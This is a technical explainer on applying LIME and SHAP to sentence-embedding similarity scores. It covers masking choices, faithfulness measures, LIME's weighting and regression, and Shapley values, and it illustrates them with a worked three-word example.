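# Explaining sentence-embedding similarity scores with LIME and SHAP: cost, faithfulness and agreement

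## How a similarity score is computed and what it means to explain it word by word

A sentence-embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so two texts can be compared by comparing their vectors. The result is a single number, the similarity score. Search engines use these scores to rank documents against a query. Other systems use them to group documents by topic, spot paraphrases, or fetch passages for a chatbot to use in its answer.

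*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, points out that a high similarity score may reflect shared meaning, looser relatedness or superficial word overlap, and that these cannot be distinguished from the number alone. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are general-purpose methods for explaining a model's output. Both treat the model as a black box. They alter the input many times, record how the output changes, and summarize the results as one number per word. Much of their use has been on classifiers, which assign a single input to a class. A similarity score depends on two inputs, so the user has to make several decisions before running either method.

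### From text to vector to score

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which the encoder takes as input. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones break into pieces.

EmbeddingGemma 2, an open model from Google, is a current example of how a model turns tokens into vectors (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). The full system also handles images, audio and video, and its text-only form has 271 million parameters. The model puts a start marker before the tokens and an end marker after them, then looks up an initial vector of 512 numbers for each token and marker. Next, 24 transformer layers revise these vectors. Attention runs in both directions, so each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before and after it. As a result, "bank" has a different vector after the last layer when it appears beside "river" than when it appears beside "loan".

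At this point there is one vector per token, and the comparison needs one per text. The step from many vectors to one is called pooling. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses mean pooling, the plain average, which *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) writes for token vectors x₁, …, xₙ as

μ = (1/n) (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Some encoders use only the end marker's vector. Others, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), use a dedicated summary token or, less often, the largest value in each position. Training normally fixes this choice, which materially affects quality, so a user cannot freely switch pooling methods afterwards. EmbeddingGemma 2 finishes with a linear projection from 512 numbers to 768 and scales the result to length 1.

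The score for two texts with vectors a and b is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator is the dot product a · b, which multiplies the vectors position by position and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Some systems skip the division and use the dot product. For vectors of length 1, as in EmbeddingGemma 2, the two scores are identical.

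The encoder processes each text separately, unlike a reranker, which takes both texts together and outputs a relevance score. An explanation method therefore needs to compute the vector of an unaltered text only once. Schechter Vera and colleagues put a short prefix before every text to name the task, and this prefix also affects the score. For sentence similarity, both texts get the same prefix, so swapping them doesn't change the score. For web search, the query and the document get different prefixes, so the score for the same two texts can change depending on which one is used as the query.

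A similarity score can be split into one part per token, but a token's part does not reflect that word alone, because the layers before pooling mix information between tokens. The split is possible because an average is a sum and the projection after it is linear. One can divide a text's vector into one part per token and take the dot product of each part with the other text's vector. Once divided by the vector's length, these products add up to the score. But the vector at the position of "river" also carries information from the neighbouring words. Opitz and colleagues raise this objection to methods that match the last-layer vectors of two texts, because a match between output vectors need not be a match between input words. Removing a word from the input and encoding the text again avoids the problem, because this also removes the word's effect on its neighbours.

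### Masks and masked scores

Take two texts, A and B, and let B have n words. A mask is a list of n zeros and ones, with a one for each word that stays and a zero for each word that goes. Write S for the set of words that stay and B_S for what remains of the text. The masked score is then

v(S) = cos(E(A), E(B_S)),

where E is the encoder. If every word stays, v(S) is the original score. There are 2ⁿ possible masks, or 1,048,576 for a sentence of 20 words, and for texts of ordinary length LIME and SHAP make do with a sample of them.

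*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this step for models in general. Most models need all their features to produce an output, so studying removal requires extending the model to incomplete inputs. The extended function must depend only on the remaining features and must match the original model when nothing is removed. This is easier with encoders than with most models, because encoders accept texts of varying length, including a sentence with a word missing. But there is more than one way to remove a word, and each gives a different v.

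A token attribution is a number for how much one word or token contributes to the score. It is positive if the word raises the score and negative if the word lowers it. LIME computes attributions by fitting a linear model to the masked scores, while SHAP averages the change in score when a word is added to sets of the other words. In their general form, both methods use only the masked scores, not attention weights, gradients or the vectors inside the encoder. A poor choice of v therefore spoils both sets of attributions, even if the rest of the calculation is done carefully.

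### A three-word example

Real encoders are too large to follow by hand, so a miniature will help. Let text A have the vector (1, 0), and keep it unchanged throughout. Text B has three words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the vector of B is the sum of the words that remain. (A sum and an average point the same way, so for the cosine it makes no difference which one pooling uses.) The eight masks give these scores:

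| Words of B kept | Mask | Vector of B | Dot product with A | Length of B's vector | Cosine v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| 1 | 100 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 001 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| 1, 2 | 110 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| 1, 3 | 101 | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.236 | 0.894 |
| 2, 3 | 011 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2.236 | 0.447 |
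| 1, 2, 3 | 111 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.828 | 0.707 |

Word 2's vector is at a right angle to A, so adding it leaves the dot product in the fourth column unchanged. But it lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.707 when added to word 1, from 0.707 to 0.447 when added to word 3, and from 0.894 to 0.707 when added to both. The cosine falls because word 2 turns B's vector away from A. The angle between them is about 27 degrees with words 1 and 3 alone, and 45 degrees with word 2 added. A word can therefore lower a cosine score merely by being about something else, whereas word 2 would have no effect on a score based on the raw dot product.

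The effect of word 3 depends on which other words are present. On its own it scores 0.707. Adding it to word 2 raises the score by 0.447, adding it to word 1 lowers the score by 0.106, and adding it to both changes nothing. Testing importance by deleting one word at a time from the full text would therefore suggest that word 3 is irrelevant, even though it changes the score when added to either word alone. Any method that reports a single number per word has to combine such effects by some rule, and LIME and SHAP use different rules.

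The miniature is simpler than a real encoder because its word vectors stay the same when other words are added or removed. In a transformer, removing one word also changes the vectors of the rest. Dividing by length already prevents the score from being a plain sum over words, and a transformer adds many more reasons why it isn't one.

### Choices that come before either method

The simplest arrangement is to hold A fixed and mask only B, as in the table. The score then depends only on B, so a method built for single inputs can explain it. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) studies two embedding models that fetch documents for a question-answering system. It explains the query and each document separately, holding everything else fixed "to avoid cross-effects". Its main method for this step, Integrated Gradients,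 uses the model's internal gradients, but the same reasoning applies to masking. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) runs LIME and SHAP on sentence pairs and reports SHAP values only for the tokens of the second sentence. Swapping the roles of A and B and running the method again gives numbers for A. The two sets of numbers should be kept separate, because each accounts for the same score and adding them would count it twice.

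The alternative is to mask both texts at once by treating the pair as one long input. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) use LIME this way as a baseline in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, but find it unsatisfactory. A word that occurs in both sentences gets two coefficients, which may differ drastically, possibly with the same sign. They also doubt that the two should be summed, because the similarity may depend on some function of the difference between the copies. One of their sentence pairs describes a man playing a harp and a man playing a keyboard. Removing "playing" from one sentence makes the texts less similar, but removing it from both makes them match on that point again, which two separate coefficients cannot express.

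Opitz and colleagues go further, arguing that because similarity depends on the interaction of two inputs, methods that give each word one number are not enough. They class LIME and Shapley values separately, as tools for explaining classifiers. Holding text A fixed answers part of this objection. We can then ask which words of text B bring it closer to A, which is a well-defined question about one input, and the table has the data to answer it. However, the answer doesn't show which word of A a given word of B matches.

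An explanation can score subword tokens, whole words or larger groups of tokens. Subword tokens are the units the encoder uses, but a fragment of a long word means little to a reader, and masking half a word leaves a string that nobody would write. Whole words are easier to read. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues remove words at random, following LIME's code, while the text masker in the official SHAP package splits the text with whatever tokenizer the user supplies. People tend to use larger units for long texts. When Randl and colleagues run LIME and a version of SHAP for comparison, they keep the running time down by grouping neighbouring tokens so that no text has more than 63 units. A 200-token document, for example, becomes 50 groups of four.

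Lozano and colleagues also produce spans, but they score the tokens first and then join neighbouring tokens whose values exceed a threshold. The two procedures can give different results. Masking four tokens together measures their joint effect, including any effect they have only in combination, whereas joining tokens afterwards keeps their separate values.

**How to remove a word.** Deleting a word shortens the text, moves later words forward, and may break the grammar. Replacing it with a special token keeps the positions intact, but that token has its own vector, which enters the average at pooling. SHAP's text masker lets the user choose the replacement and has a setting for collapsing a run of masked tokens into one.

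Randl and colleagues measured how much the replacement can matter for Integrated Gradients, which needs a blank version of the text as its starting point. They tried four ways of blanking out the tokens and tested the resulting explanations on 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions. Their measure compares how the score changes when the tokens rated most important are removed first with how it changes when those rated least important are removed first. Higher values are better.

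| Replacement | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| unknown-word token | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| mask token | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| zeros | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| padding token | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The unknown-word token did best on both models. The mask token, perhaps the obvious choice, came second on one and last on the other. Randl and colleagues suggest that a padding token stands for empty space outside the text, while an unknown-word token prompts the model to infer a meaning. These results come from a gradient method that blanks out the whole text at once, so the ranking may not hold for LIME and SHAP, where most masks remove only some of the words. They still suggest that the choice of replacement token matters. EmbeddingGemma 2 also calls for care because it descends from a decoder-only language model, a type that normally learns by predicting the next token and doesn't need a mask token in training.

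Some parts of the input, such as the task prefix, should never be masked. If the prefix goes into the masker with the sentence, its words will also receive attributions, and some of the altered texts will reach the encoder without the required instruction. Adding the prefix after masking is safer.

**Score of an empty text.** Removing every word leaves the miniature with the vector (0, 0), for which the cosine formula divides zero by zero, so the table uses a score of 0 by convention. With a real encoder, an empty text still has a vector and a defined cosine with A. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, always adds its start and end markers, and usually a prefix. This cosine need not be near 0. Embedding vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, and when they do, even unrelated texts get clearly positive scores. Schechter Vera and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes random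 pairs towards a right angle, where the cosine is 0.

The convention matters because SHAP measures contributions relative to the empty text. Suppose that in the miniature a token with the vector (0.5, 0.5) replaces each removed word. The "empty" text is then three replacement tokens with the total (1.5, 1.5), and it scores 0.707, the same as the full text. The three words' attributions must then sum to zero, whereas under the table's convention they sum to 0.707. Both results are valid, but they measure contributions from different starting points, so a published attribution is hard to interpret without knowing its starting point.

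Lozano and colleagues look for passages where two sentences differ, so they explain a dissimilarity score, and a high value marks a token that makes the sentences less similar. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues explain a cosine distance. For LIME and SHAP, replacing v(S) with 1 − v(S) reverses the sign of every attribution but doesn't change its size. The constant 1 affects only the starting value. In the table, adding word 2 to the other two words changes the similarity by −0.187 and the dissimilarity by +0.187.

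Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues treat the constant differently. Their method assigns a number to each pair of features, and when they convert the explanation from distance to similarity, they spread the constant 1 evenly over all the pairs. A pair that contributes nothing to the distance therefore makes a small positive contribution to the similarity. The conversion reverses the order of importance but does not simply flip the signs.

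### A different task under the same name

Many systems use both an embedding model and SHAP but don't explain a similarity score word by word. In *AI-Powered Resume Screening*, Suh and Zaber present one such system for recruiters, using 962 resumes. It encodes resumes and job descriptions with Sentence-BERT, a widely used family of encoders, and scores each match by cosine similarity. A separate XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, sorts candidates into 25 job categories. SHAP explains only this classifier.

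In a pipeline like this, SHAP divides a category prediction among the classifier's inputs. If those inputs are the coordinates of an embedding, SHAP assigns a number to each coordinate, but no coordinate corresponds to a word. If the match score itself is an input, SHAP can show that it weighed heavily in the decision, but not why the score was high or low. Explaining to a candidate why a resume matched a job poorly requires masking words in the resume and encoding it again for each mask. SHAP's run times on decision trees do not apply to an encoder either, because they depend on fast algorithms that work only for trees.

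### Faithfulness and plausibility

The numbers a method produces can be judged on plausibility and on faithfulness, which are different qualities. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers often measure plausibility against human annotations. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, defines it as the match between the tokens an explanation selects and those annotators selected, and treats faithfulness as whether the explanation's tokens influence the prediction.

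*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. This definition suits LIME and SHAP better than the one about how the model reached its output, because they work only from masked scores and have no access to the model's inner process. Their explanations can still be right or wrong about how the score changes when words are removed.

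An attribution can be faithful to the encoder and still look wrong to a reader, as an example with negation shows. Let B be a copy of A with the word "not" added. Nearly anyone asked which word matters most for comparing the two would mark "not". But Opitz and colleagues report several lines of evidence that text-similarity models take too little account of negation. In one test, where documents differed only by a negation, most search models ranked them at about chance level or worse. If an encoder gives A and B almost the same vector, then removing "not" barely changes the score, and a faithful attribution for the word is close to zero. A reader would expect a larger value, but the small one reveals a real defect in the encoder, which an attribution that singled out "not" would hide.

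For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they argue, would not need the explanations. They also argue that explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the specific highlights are arbitrary. The worst case, in their view, is a plausible but unfaithful explanation in a setting with real consequences, such as when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

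They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Answering that requires a measure of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

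Two of these metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rank explanations differently in the three-word example if the cosine replaces the class probability they were designed for. Sufficiency is the original score minus the score of the selected words alone, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the original score minus the score after deleting the selected words, and higher is better. Suppose one explanation selects word 1 and another selects words 1 and 3. Word 1 alone has the better sufficiency, at 0.707 − 1 = −0.293 compared with 0.707 − 0.894 = −0.187 for the pair. The pair has the better comprehensiveness, at 0.707 − 0 = 0.707 compared with 0.707 − 0.447 = 0.260 for word 1. Both calculations use correct entries from the same table. The rankings differ because sufficiency measures whether the selected words are enough to produce the score, while comprehensiveness measures how much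 the score depends on them.

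## LIME: fitting a linear model to altered texts

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built LIME on the assumption that even a complicated model is almost linear near a single input. To explain a similarity score, LIME makes copies of one text with some words removed and scores each copy. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the score from which words are present. Each word's coefficient in this model is its token attribution.

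### One text pair, step by step

Suppose text A is "A man is playing a harp." and text B is "A man is playing a keyboard." LIME keeps A fixed and alters B.

The text explainer in the official LIME code first lists the m distinct words of B. Here m is six, because the code compares exact strings and so treats "A" and "a" as different words. To make an altered text, it draws a whole number from 1 to m, all equally likely, and removes that many words at random. If it draws 2 and picks "is" and "keyboard", the mask is 110110 and the encoder receives "A man playing a ." This text's cosine with A is the masked score v(S). The LIME documentation gives 5,000 as the default number of texts. The first is the unaltered B, which never recurs because every draw removes at least one word.

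Each altered text then gets a weight for its closeness to the original:

π = √exp(−d²/25²),

where d is 100 times the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the mask and a list of m ones. This cosine has nothing to do with embeddings, since it compares lists of zeros and ones. For a mask that keeps k of the m words it equals √(k/m), so the weight simplifies to

π = exp(−8 (1 − √(k/m))²).

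Mardaoui and Garreau point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) that the weight LIME gives an altered text depends only on how many words are missing. Removing "the" therefore counts as the same size of change as removing "not", even if the encoder responds to them differently.

For a 20-word text, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.99. The weight falls to 0.50 with half the words missing, 0.14 with three quarters missing and 0.008 with only one word left. Nearly empty copies therefore hardly affect the linear model, but half-empty ones still affect it considerably, so the default neighbourhood is fairly wide.

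The last step is a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. Write zᵢⱼ for the entry of mask i for word j . LIME chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁, …, βₘ that minimize

Σᵢ πᵢ (v(Sᵢ) − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − βₘzᵢₘ)² + λ (β₁² + … + βₘ²).

The first part is the surrogate's weighted squared error over all the altered texts. The second part is the penalty, with λ = 1 by default. With 5,000 texts and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty is so much smaller than the first part that Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis.

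### What the code does to an ordinary sentence

Some of the default settings suit a classifier that counts words better than an encoder that reads them in order.

By default, the code removes every occurrence of a repeated word together and gives the word one coefficient. If a text contains "bank" twice, once for a river and once for a loan, the coefficient covers both. The documentation recommends switching this setting off only for models that use word order, as a transformer encoder does. With the setting off, each occurrence gets its own coefficient, but the code replaces words with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. The encoder will break this string into pieces and treat it as part of the sentence. The user can supply another string, such as the encoder's own unknown-word token. If the user supplies an empty string, the code deletes each occurrence separately.

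The code splits text at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore, and it never removes those characters, so a text with every word deleted still contains its spaces and punctuation. It also splits "don't" into "don" and "t", which divides the negation between two fragments that mean little separately. A user can avoid this by supplying a different splitting function.

The code also limits how many words it scores, to ten by default. For any limit above six, it first fits a regression to all the words with almost no penalty and keeps the words with the largest coefficients in absolute value. It then fits the final regression to those words alone. For a limit of six or fewer, it adds words one at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most. By default, a sentence with 20 distinct words therefore comes back with ten of them unscored, which is not the same as a score of zero.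 Turning this selection off gives every word a score.

### Passing a similarity score to a tool for classifiers

The text explainer requires a function that takes a list of strings and returns an array of class probabilities, with a row for each string and a column for each class. A similarity score is not a probability and can be negative, but this doesn't affect the fit, because the code runs the regression on one column of the array and never checks that the rows sum to one.

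A workable wrapper encodes the list of altered texts, computes their cosines with the stored vector of A, and returns two columns, 1 − cos and cos. By default, LIME explains the second column, which is the similarity. A wrapper that returns only the cosine also works if the user selects column 0.

When LIME is set to explain the class with the highest probability, it can explain dissimilarity instead of similarity. For a pair with a similarity of 0.3, the larger of the two columns is the dissimilarity, 0.7, so every sign in the explanation would be the reverse of what the user expects. The graphical output is also misleading because it labels the similarity and dissimilarity values "Prediction probabilities".

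Some users may want to make the cosine look like a probability. Rescaling it to (1 + cos)/2 is harmless and essentially halves every coefficient. An S-shaped function such as the logistic compresses some differences in score more than others, so LIME would be explaining a different function, and the relative sizes of the coefficients would change too.

### The three-word example

In the three-word example, the 4,999 draws can produce only seven different masks. The table shows how often each mask occurs, its weight, its score, and the fitted surrogate's prediction for it.

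| Words of B kept | Share of draws | Weight | v(S) | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.452 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 0.240 | 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.240 | 0.707 | 0.582 |
| 1, 2 | 1/9 | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.669 |
| 1, 3 | 1/9 | 0.764 | 0.894 | 0.980 |
| 2, 3 | 1/9 | 0.764 | 0.447 | 0.401 |
| 1, 2, 3 | first row only | 1 | 0.707 | 0.798 |

As the number of draws grows, the coefficients approach 0.398 for word 1, −0.182 for word 2 and 0.130 for word 3, with an intercept of 0.452. At the default of 5,000 texts, the ridge penalty and the extra row for the full text shift these values by less than 0.003.

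Word 3 gets a positive coefficient even though deleting it from the full text does not change the score, because the fit also reflects its effect on the shorter texts.

The coefficients sum to 0.346, and adding the intercept gives 0.798. Neither figure equals the similarity score, 0.707. The objective does not require the surrogate to reproduce the score of the full text, which is one row among 5,000 and carries about 0.06 percent of the total weight. The surrogate mainly fits the two-word texts, which carry 76 percent of the weight, and the one-word texts, which carry 24 percent. The empty text makes up a third of the draws but has only 0.03 percent of the weight. Changing its score from 0 to 0.707 would move each coefficient by only about 0.002, so LIME users need not worry much about how an encoder scores an empty text.

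The introduction to the LIME package interprets coefficients as the effects of deleting words. In its example, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and two words from the header have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both lowers the probability to about 0.31, as the coefficients predict. This works less well for the three-word text. Subtracting a word's coefficient from the score predicts 0.889 without word 2, close to the true 0.894, but it predicts 0.309 without word 1 (the true score is 0.447) and 0.577 without word 3 (the true score is 0.707). A coefficient averages a word's effect over many altered texts, so it need not match the effect of any particular deletion.

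The weights strongly affect the result. If all the draws counted equally, the coefficients would be 0.67, −0.05 and 0.40, with an intercept of 0.08, and word 3 would look three times as important as it does under the default weights. Feature selection also affects the result. With a limit of two words, LIME would drop word 3, and the refitted coefficients of words 1 and 2 would be 0.32 and −0.26 instead of 0.40 and −0.18.

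### What the coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the limit for texts of any length, assuming no feature selection. Their formula has a simple consequence for comparing two words. Let v̄ⱼ be the weighted average score of the altered texts that contain word j. Then in the limit

βᵢ − βⱼ = C (v̄ᵢ − v̄ⱼ),

where C is a positive number that depends only on the number of distinct words and the kernel width (the 25 in the weight formula). LIME therefore ranks words by the average score of the texts in which they appear. In the three-word example these averages are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.68, and C is 1.76.

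The limit is also linear in the function that LIME explains, so the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. In search, a user can see which words of a query put one document above another by running LIME on the query twice, once with each document held fixed, and subtracting the coefficients. If both runs use the same masks and no feature selection, the result is exactly the LIME explanation of the difference between the two scores.

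Mardaoui and Garreau also test whether LIME gives sensible explanations of models simple enough to understand without it. If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, that word's coefficient tends to 1 and the others tend to 0. They also study linear models on TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text, give rare words more weight, and are then scaled to length 1. If the model's weights are the TF-IDF vector of a text A, its output for a text B is the cosine similarity between A and B, as an older search engine might compute it. When LIME explains that output for a long text B in which no single word dominates, each word's coefficient is roughly 1.36 times the word's term in the cosine.

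The factor is above 1 because removing words from B shortens its vector, and scaling it back to length 1 enlarges the terms that remain. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, but experiments at the default width matched it well. So LIME recovers the right quantities up to a constant for word-count similarity, but Mardaoui and Garreau do not prove a similar result for transformers.

### How well the surrogate fits

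Along with the coefficients, the code returns an R² score for the surrogate:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ (v(Sᵢ) − gᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ (v(Sᵢ) − v̄)²,

where gᵢ is the surrogate's prediction for altered text i and v̄ is the weighted average of all the scores. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explain how to read it. At 1 the surrogate matches the model perfectly, at 0 it does no better than the best constant, and below 0 it does worse.

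In the three-word example, the surrogate misses the score of the full text by 0.09 even though R² is 0.83. This can happen because R² is an average over the altered texts, and the full text contributes little to it. The code also returns the surrogate's prediction for the full text, which is worth comparing with the true score.

A low R² means that adding up separate word effects can't account for how the score changes as words are removed, not that the similarity score is wrong. The encoder may be responding to combinations of words, or the score may fall sharply once a few key words are gone. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, advises against trusting an explanation whose surrogate fits poorly. That is sound advice, but the user should first check whether the ten-word limit caused the poor fit, since R² describes the surrogate after feature selection.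 A high R² is also weak evidence of a good fit when there are few altered texts, because LIME calculates it on the same texts it used to fit the surrogate.

Gaudel and colleagues found that narrowing the kernel can worsen a poor fit, although a smaller neighbourhood should look more linear. On a classifier for tabular wine data, a narrow kernel put nearly all the weight on the original input, and every coefficient became zero. The same would happen to the three-word text with a kernel width of 1 instead of 25. Even a text with one word missing would have a weight below 10⁻⁷⁰, so only the full text would affect the fit, and the penalty would push all three coefficients to zero. Gaudel and colleagues propose making each feature partly present, with smaller changes for a narrower neighbourhood. They note that this is not possible for text, where a word is either present or absent.

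Smaller changes of width can also alter the conclusion. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 10 and a positive one above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. An explanation whose coefficients keep their signs and order at widths of, say, 15, 25 and 50 deserves more confidence than one computed only at the default.

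### Why repeated runs differ

The encoder always returns the same score for the same text, but running LIME twice on the same text pair gives slightly different coefficients because each run draws different masks. If the masked scores were an exact linear function of the masks, any reasonably varied set of masks would give the same coefficients. When they aren't, the best-fitting coefficients depend on which masks are drawn. The part of the score that the surrogate cannot fit therefore causes both the variation between runs and a low R².

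For the three-word text at the default 5,000 masks, the standard large-sample formula for weighted regression gives a standard deviation between runs of about 0.006 for the coefficients of words 1 and 3 and 0.004 for that of word 2, which is small compared with the coefficients themselves. The noise falls only with the square root of the number of masks, so at 100 masks it would be about seven times as large, and word 3's coefficient of 0.13 would typically be off by 0.04.

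Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge as the number of masks grows, but their guarantee requires far too many masks to be useful for planning. The required number rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes another factor of around 10⁶⁹ at the default width. LIME needs far fewer in practice. When they ran it 100 times at default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, using a simple decision tree as the model, the coefficients clustered around the values their theory predicts.

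Many users work with far fewer masks. Interpreto, another explanation library, defaults to 100. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME with 32 masks as a baseline for explaining classifiers built from language models, on documents that average about 37 segments. With fewer masks than coefficients, the masked scores alone cannot determine the coefficients. The ridge penalty is also no longer negligible. Even if 32 texts contained the three-word masks in their expected proportions, the default penalty would shrink word 1's coefficient from 0.40 to 0.26 and word 3's from 0.13 to 0.06.

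Stability can also mean that a small change to the text leaves the explanation much the same. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, study this for text classifiers by searching for word swaps that preserve the meaning and the predicted class but change LIME's ranking of words. In one example about dogs and tennis, replacing "play" with "toy" moves "tennis" from seventh place, with a weight of 0.04, to first, with a weight of 3.04.

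Examples like this are hard to interpret. The search looks for the worst case, and the classifier itself may respond differently to "toy tennis", in which case LIME's explanation should change. The measured size of the change also depends heavily on how the two rankings are compared. For a description of heartburn with two words swapped, Burger and colleagues obtain similarities between the old and new explanations from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure. They also report that LIME's explanations of the same document sometimes differ substantially between random initializations. This is better evidence against LIME itself, because neither the text nor the model has changed.

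These studies include no comparable measurements for sentence-embedding scores. However, when Lozano and colleagues used LIME to mark the words that make two sentences dissimilar, they got their best result with a threshold of 0.001, which is so close to zero that sampling noise alone may determine whether a word with almost no effect is marked.

Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible but no more accurate. Running LIME with several seeds and reporting the spread is more informative. For short texts, sampling is unnecessary. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 possible masks, fewer than the 5,000 texts that LIME scores by default. It is possible to score each mask once and fit the regression directly, multiplying each mask's weight by its probability of being drawn. For a mask that removes s of the m words, that probability is 1/m divided by the number of ways to choose s words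 from m. The result is the limit that repeated runs of LIME approximate, and it is the same every time.

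## SHAP: averaging each word's contribution over all subsets

In the three-word example, the effect of adding word 3 depends on which words are already present. SHAP averages a word's effect over all subsets of the other words, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the words of text B and the winnings are the similarity score.

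### The Shapley value

Let N be the set of all M words in text B. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The last factor is the change in the masked score when word i joins S.

Suppose we start from the fully masked text and put the words back one at a time in a random order, each in its original position. The Shapley value of word i is the average change in the score when word i returns, taken over all M! orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of these orders in which exactly the words in S return before word i.

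Three words have six orders. The changes below come from the table of masked scores for the three-word example.

| Order of return | Change from word 1 | Change from word 2 | Change from word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −0.293 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | −0.187 | −0.106 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.447 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.187 | −0.187 | 0.707 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.260 | −0.260 | 0.707 |
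| Average | 0.569 | −0.155 | 0.293 |

Each row adds up to 0.707, because inserting the words in any order takes the score from 0 for the empty text to 0.707 for the full text. The averages therefore also add up to 0.707. Word 3 contributes nothing when it comes last but a great deal when it comes first, and its average of 0.293 lies between the two.

### What the axioms require of a similarity score

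Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four requirements, usually called axioms.

The efficiency property requires SHAP values to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the full text minus the score of the fully masked text. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to this difference.

The null-player axiom assigns zero to any word that doesn't change the score, whatever other words are present. Few words meet this condition when the score is a cosine. If the score were the raw dot product, word 2 would meet it, and the three words' values would be exactly 1, 0 and 1.

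LIME doesn't satisfy this axiom. Suppose a three-word text scores 1 when words 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. At LIME's default settings the coefficient of word 3 tends to about −0.17, although word 3 never affects the score.

Symmetry requires two words to have equal values if they have the same effect when added to any set of the other words. Two copies of a word would meet this condition in the miniature, but in a transformer they have different neighbours and positions, so their values can differ.

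SHAP values are linear, so a word's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each score. As with LIME, a user can therefore compare two documents by subtracting one set of values from the other. Likewise, a word's value for a text's average similarity to several documents is the average of its values for each document.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, also stress a property called consistency. If a word adds at least as much to the score under one encoder as under another, whichever other words are present, its SHAP value must be at least as high under the first. This is useful for checking whether "not" affects the score more under a new encoder than under an old one, provided both use the same masking.

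Values can satisfy every axiom and still mislead if the replacement token is unsuitable.

### The score of the fully masked text

The Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the score of the fully masked text affects SHAP far more than LIME. Suppose removed words are deleted and the encoder gives an empty text a similarity of 0.3 with text A instead of 0. Each word comes first in 1/M of the orders, so every Shapley value falls by 0.3/M. In the three-word example, the values become 0.469, −0.255 and 0.193. The words keep the same ranking, but in a longer text a small positive value could turn negative.

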